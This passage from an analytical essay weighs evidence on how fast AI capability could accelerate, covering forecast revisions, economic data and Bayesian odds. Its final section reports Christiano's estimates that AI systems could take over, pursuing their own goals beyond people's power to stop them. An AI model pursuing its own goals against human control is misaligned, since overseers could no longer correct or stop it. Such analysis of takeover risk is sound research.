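Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find anything to bet on because both expected steady growth, though Yudkowsky expected it to end suddenly with everyone's death. They settled on whether AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad within a few years, which Yudkowsky thought slightly more likely than Christiano did. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. That result slightly favors Yudkowsky, but it concerns the speed of progress in mathematics and is little evidence about whether there is a threshold for a hard takeoff.

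A rough calculation with illustrative probabilities shows how much the broader record can shift the odds. Suppose someone starts with even odds between the gradual view and some version of a hard takeoff, and thinks progress as smooth as we have seen was 90% likely if the gradual view is right. The size of the shift depends on how likely the same record was under that version of a hard takeoff.

| View compared with the gradual one | Chance it gave to the record so far | Resulting odds, gradual view first |
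|---|---|---|
| A threshold, with smooth progress before it | 90% | 50–50 |
| A threshold, with some earlier jumps | 60% | 60–40 |
| A small team with little compute | 5% | 95–5 |

The calculation in the middle row is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. Someone who had expected several more jumps like AlphaGo should lose only a little confidence. The small-team version does far worse because it also has to explain why AI became so useful in an industry with thousands of researchers and enormous data centers.

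People don't all start from even odds. In 2022 Astral Codex Ten reported that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, and that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave his output test a 69% chance of coming true. If Christiano had used the 90% and 60% figures, the record would have lowered his estimate from one in three to one in four.

Grouping all the hard-takeoff views together is also misleading. Suppose someone begins with a one-third chance each for the gradual view, a later threshold and the small team. With the same figures, the chances become 58%, 39% and 3%. The total for a hard takeoff falls from 67% to 42%, but only because the small team has become much less likely. The chance of a later threshold rises from 33% to 39%.

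Yudkowsky's 2002 chapter already described a long period in which AI gave programmers only modest help, so he did not invent the threshold after 2020. This weakens the objection that placing a threshold in the future is just a way to rescue a failed prediction. However, he gave no clear way to tell how close the threshold is. That should count somewhat against his theory, because a theory that fits every possible record before the disaster can't gain support from any of them.

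### A curve that looks gradual for years

A hard takeoff might not need a threshold. Suppose AI's ability doubles in 12 months, and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. The first four doublings take 12, 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months, about 35 months in total. All the remaining doublings, however many there are, fit into the next 25 months. Someone who studied the first three years would see steady, moderately accelerating improvement with no jump.

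The first seven doublings would take about 47 months, and all the remaining ones would fit into roughly one more year. In reality some physical limit would stop the process before then. But that limit might be far above human ability, in which case smooth growth would have led to a hard takeoff.

Small errors in the early data can change the forecast a lot. If each doubling took 10% less time instead of 20%, the fourth would take 8.7 months instead of 6.1, and the end of the curve would be almost 79 months away instead of 25. If doublings stopped getting shorter once they reached six months, there would be only about four more in those 25 months. Researchers have only a few imprecisely measured doublings to tell these cases apart. Epoch AI had this problem in 2026, when curves that keep getting steeper predicted capability scores nearly as well as a steady trend.

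A record of gradual progress can fit a curve that explodes later, but so can almost any short record, so the fit doesn't make a hard takeoff likely. It does mean that a few years of gradual progress aren't strong evidence that the following years will be gradual too. Evidence about why doubling times are getting shorter, such as how much AI contributes to research, is more useful than another point on the curve.

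### Has AI sped up the economy?

Neither kind of takeoff has begun by Christiano's output test, since world output isn't close to doubling in four years. AI use is common but far from universal. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 16% of US employees used it daily in the third quarter.

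The effect on profits is less clear. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported some effect on operating profit, the same share as before. A company can benefit from AI without being able to trace the benefit to its profits, and competition may force it to pass much of the benefit on to customers. But if the economy were about to grow by 19% a year, we would presumably see a larger effect on profits than this.

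Software should be among the first industries to change, since AI is so good at writing code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Code changes per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

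Most of the extra coding therefore didn't become extra products that people used. Somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade customers to try it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a broader version of this argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think its effects will come only as fast as people and organizations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

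So far the economic data fit Yudkowsky's expectations at least as well as Christiano's. AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month in 2026, with no visible effect on world output. Christiano expected weaker AI to have large effects before very powerful AI arrived, and that could still happen over the next few years. But if other organizations adopt AI slowly, economic growth would give little warning of a takeoff inside AI companies. An AI company can start using a better research model the day it finishes training, while a hospital or a bank might take years to adopt one.

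### How have the forecasts fared?

Most forecasts that give a date for a takeoff can't be checked yet because that date hasn't arrived. In a 2023 forecast for Open Philanthropy, Davidson predicted that full automation would come three years after AI could do a fifth of cognitive tasks. This is hard to check because nobody has established when AI reached that point.

The AI Futures Project has made more specific predictions and revised them often. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI companies automate their research and quickly reach superintelligence. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) predicted when AI would become a "superhuman coder". The group later forecast a more demanding milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

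| Date of forecast | Milestone | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Medians of 2027 or 2028, depending on the method |
| May 2025 | Superhuman coder | Median of 2029, after changes to one method |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | Three to five years later than the group had thought in April |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029, from the group's most bullish member |
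| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |

The ranges were wide from the start. One April forecast with a median of 2027 had an 80% interval from 2025 to 2039. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes the December revision mainly to better modeling of how AI speeds up research, and only secondarily to new evidence. The revision changed the forecast by several years, which shows how much such forecasts depend on the model.

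The change in November 2026 came mostly from METR's report. Lifland and colleagues calculate that a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%. When they then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's finding, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

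Keeping the simulations that fit the latest data is a sensible first step, but if the model was badly wrong about the present, the few that fit may have done so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the source of the error but reached no firm conclusion. METR's estimate could also be too high, in which case the August model might have been closer to the truth.

On another measure, AI progress is far behind the AI 2027 scenario. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used OpenAI and Google data on the length of tasks their models could complete with 80% reliability in real internal work. The scenario implied tasks more than 110 times as long. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than in the scenario.

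AI research could be ahead of the scenario even if the length of real tasks AI can complete is far behind. Researchers may gain a great deal from models that do thousands of short tasks quickly, even if someone has to check and combine the results. If so, AI could double the pace of research and still be a long way from replacing researchers. Or one of the measurements may be wrong. Naam's comparison is a good reason to distrust forecasts that convert benchmark scores directly into months of autonomous work.

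Other forecasters disagree about which step will be hard. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. He imagined telling a system to make a better version of itself and leaving it to do so. That would be full automation of AI research, though not necessarily self-sustaining acceleration.

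Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, similarly distinguishes automating AI research from reaching superintelligence. METR's report is evidence that companies will automate AI research soon. People who expect a slower path to superintelligence mostly doubt the next step, from an excellent AI researcher to an AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, because that may require data from fields outside AI. Lifland and colleagues think AI at that level has a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Much of their disagreement with Tadepalli is therefore about this later step, which METR didn't study.

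Optimists and skeptics about speed disagree less than it might seem, because someone who expects full automation to take a long time can still see a substantial chance that AI will advance much sooner. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, and the economist Ege Erdil discussed the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. Erdil put it at around 20%, even though his median date for full automation was 2040.

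In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried a better way to compare such views. They asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten people with strong general forecasting records how they would change their predictions if AI systems got certain results on tests. Asking in advance makes it harder for people to explain away surprising results later. With only 18 participants, the study is not a reliable guide to what experts think.

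### Christiano's warning

In November 2026 Christiano, still the best-known advocate of the gradual view, gave three public lectures in Toronto. He began with what he called his most important sentence, that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells reports in *Driverless* (2026) that by takeover he meant AI systems pursuing their own goals with people no longer able to stop them. He thought the chance was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

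A few days later, he gave shorter-term estimates in Patel's (2026) interview, *Paul Christiano*. He saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if the industry didn't slow down, and put the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him saying that his main short-term worry is the automation of AI development. Christiano had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board but said he was speaking as a private citizen.

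The warning is compatible with Christiano's long-held view that AI would become mediocre at improving itself before it became great at it. A rapid acceleration can follow from that without any hidden threshold, so the warning doesn't mean that he has adopted Yudkowsky's theory. Mowshowitz thinks that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described a remarkably similar world in 2016. A takeover also wouldn't require a hard takeoff, since people could lose control of AI that had improved gradually.

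But a takeoff in 2027 could count as fast by Christiano's own test, which calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. If output kept growing at 3% a year until superintelligence arrived and then doubled within twelve months, no four-year doubling would have come first. If companies instead needed several years to build the necessary factories and robots, the four-year doubling might come first, and the test would count the takeoff as slow even if AI had gone from human level to far beyond it in a few months.

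Christiano's numbers are personal judgments, and they rely partly on the same evidence as other forecasts from that month. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano cited both the flood of mathematical results and METR's finding. Lifland and colleagues called METR's report their single biggest reason for changing their forecast. Cotra used it to argue that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Davidson also cited it when he moved strongly toward expecting earlier automation of AI research. If METR's estimate turned out to be much too high, all four forecasts would lose some support.
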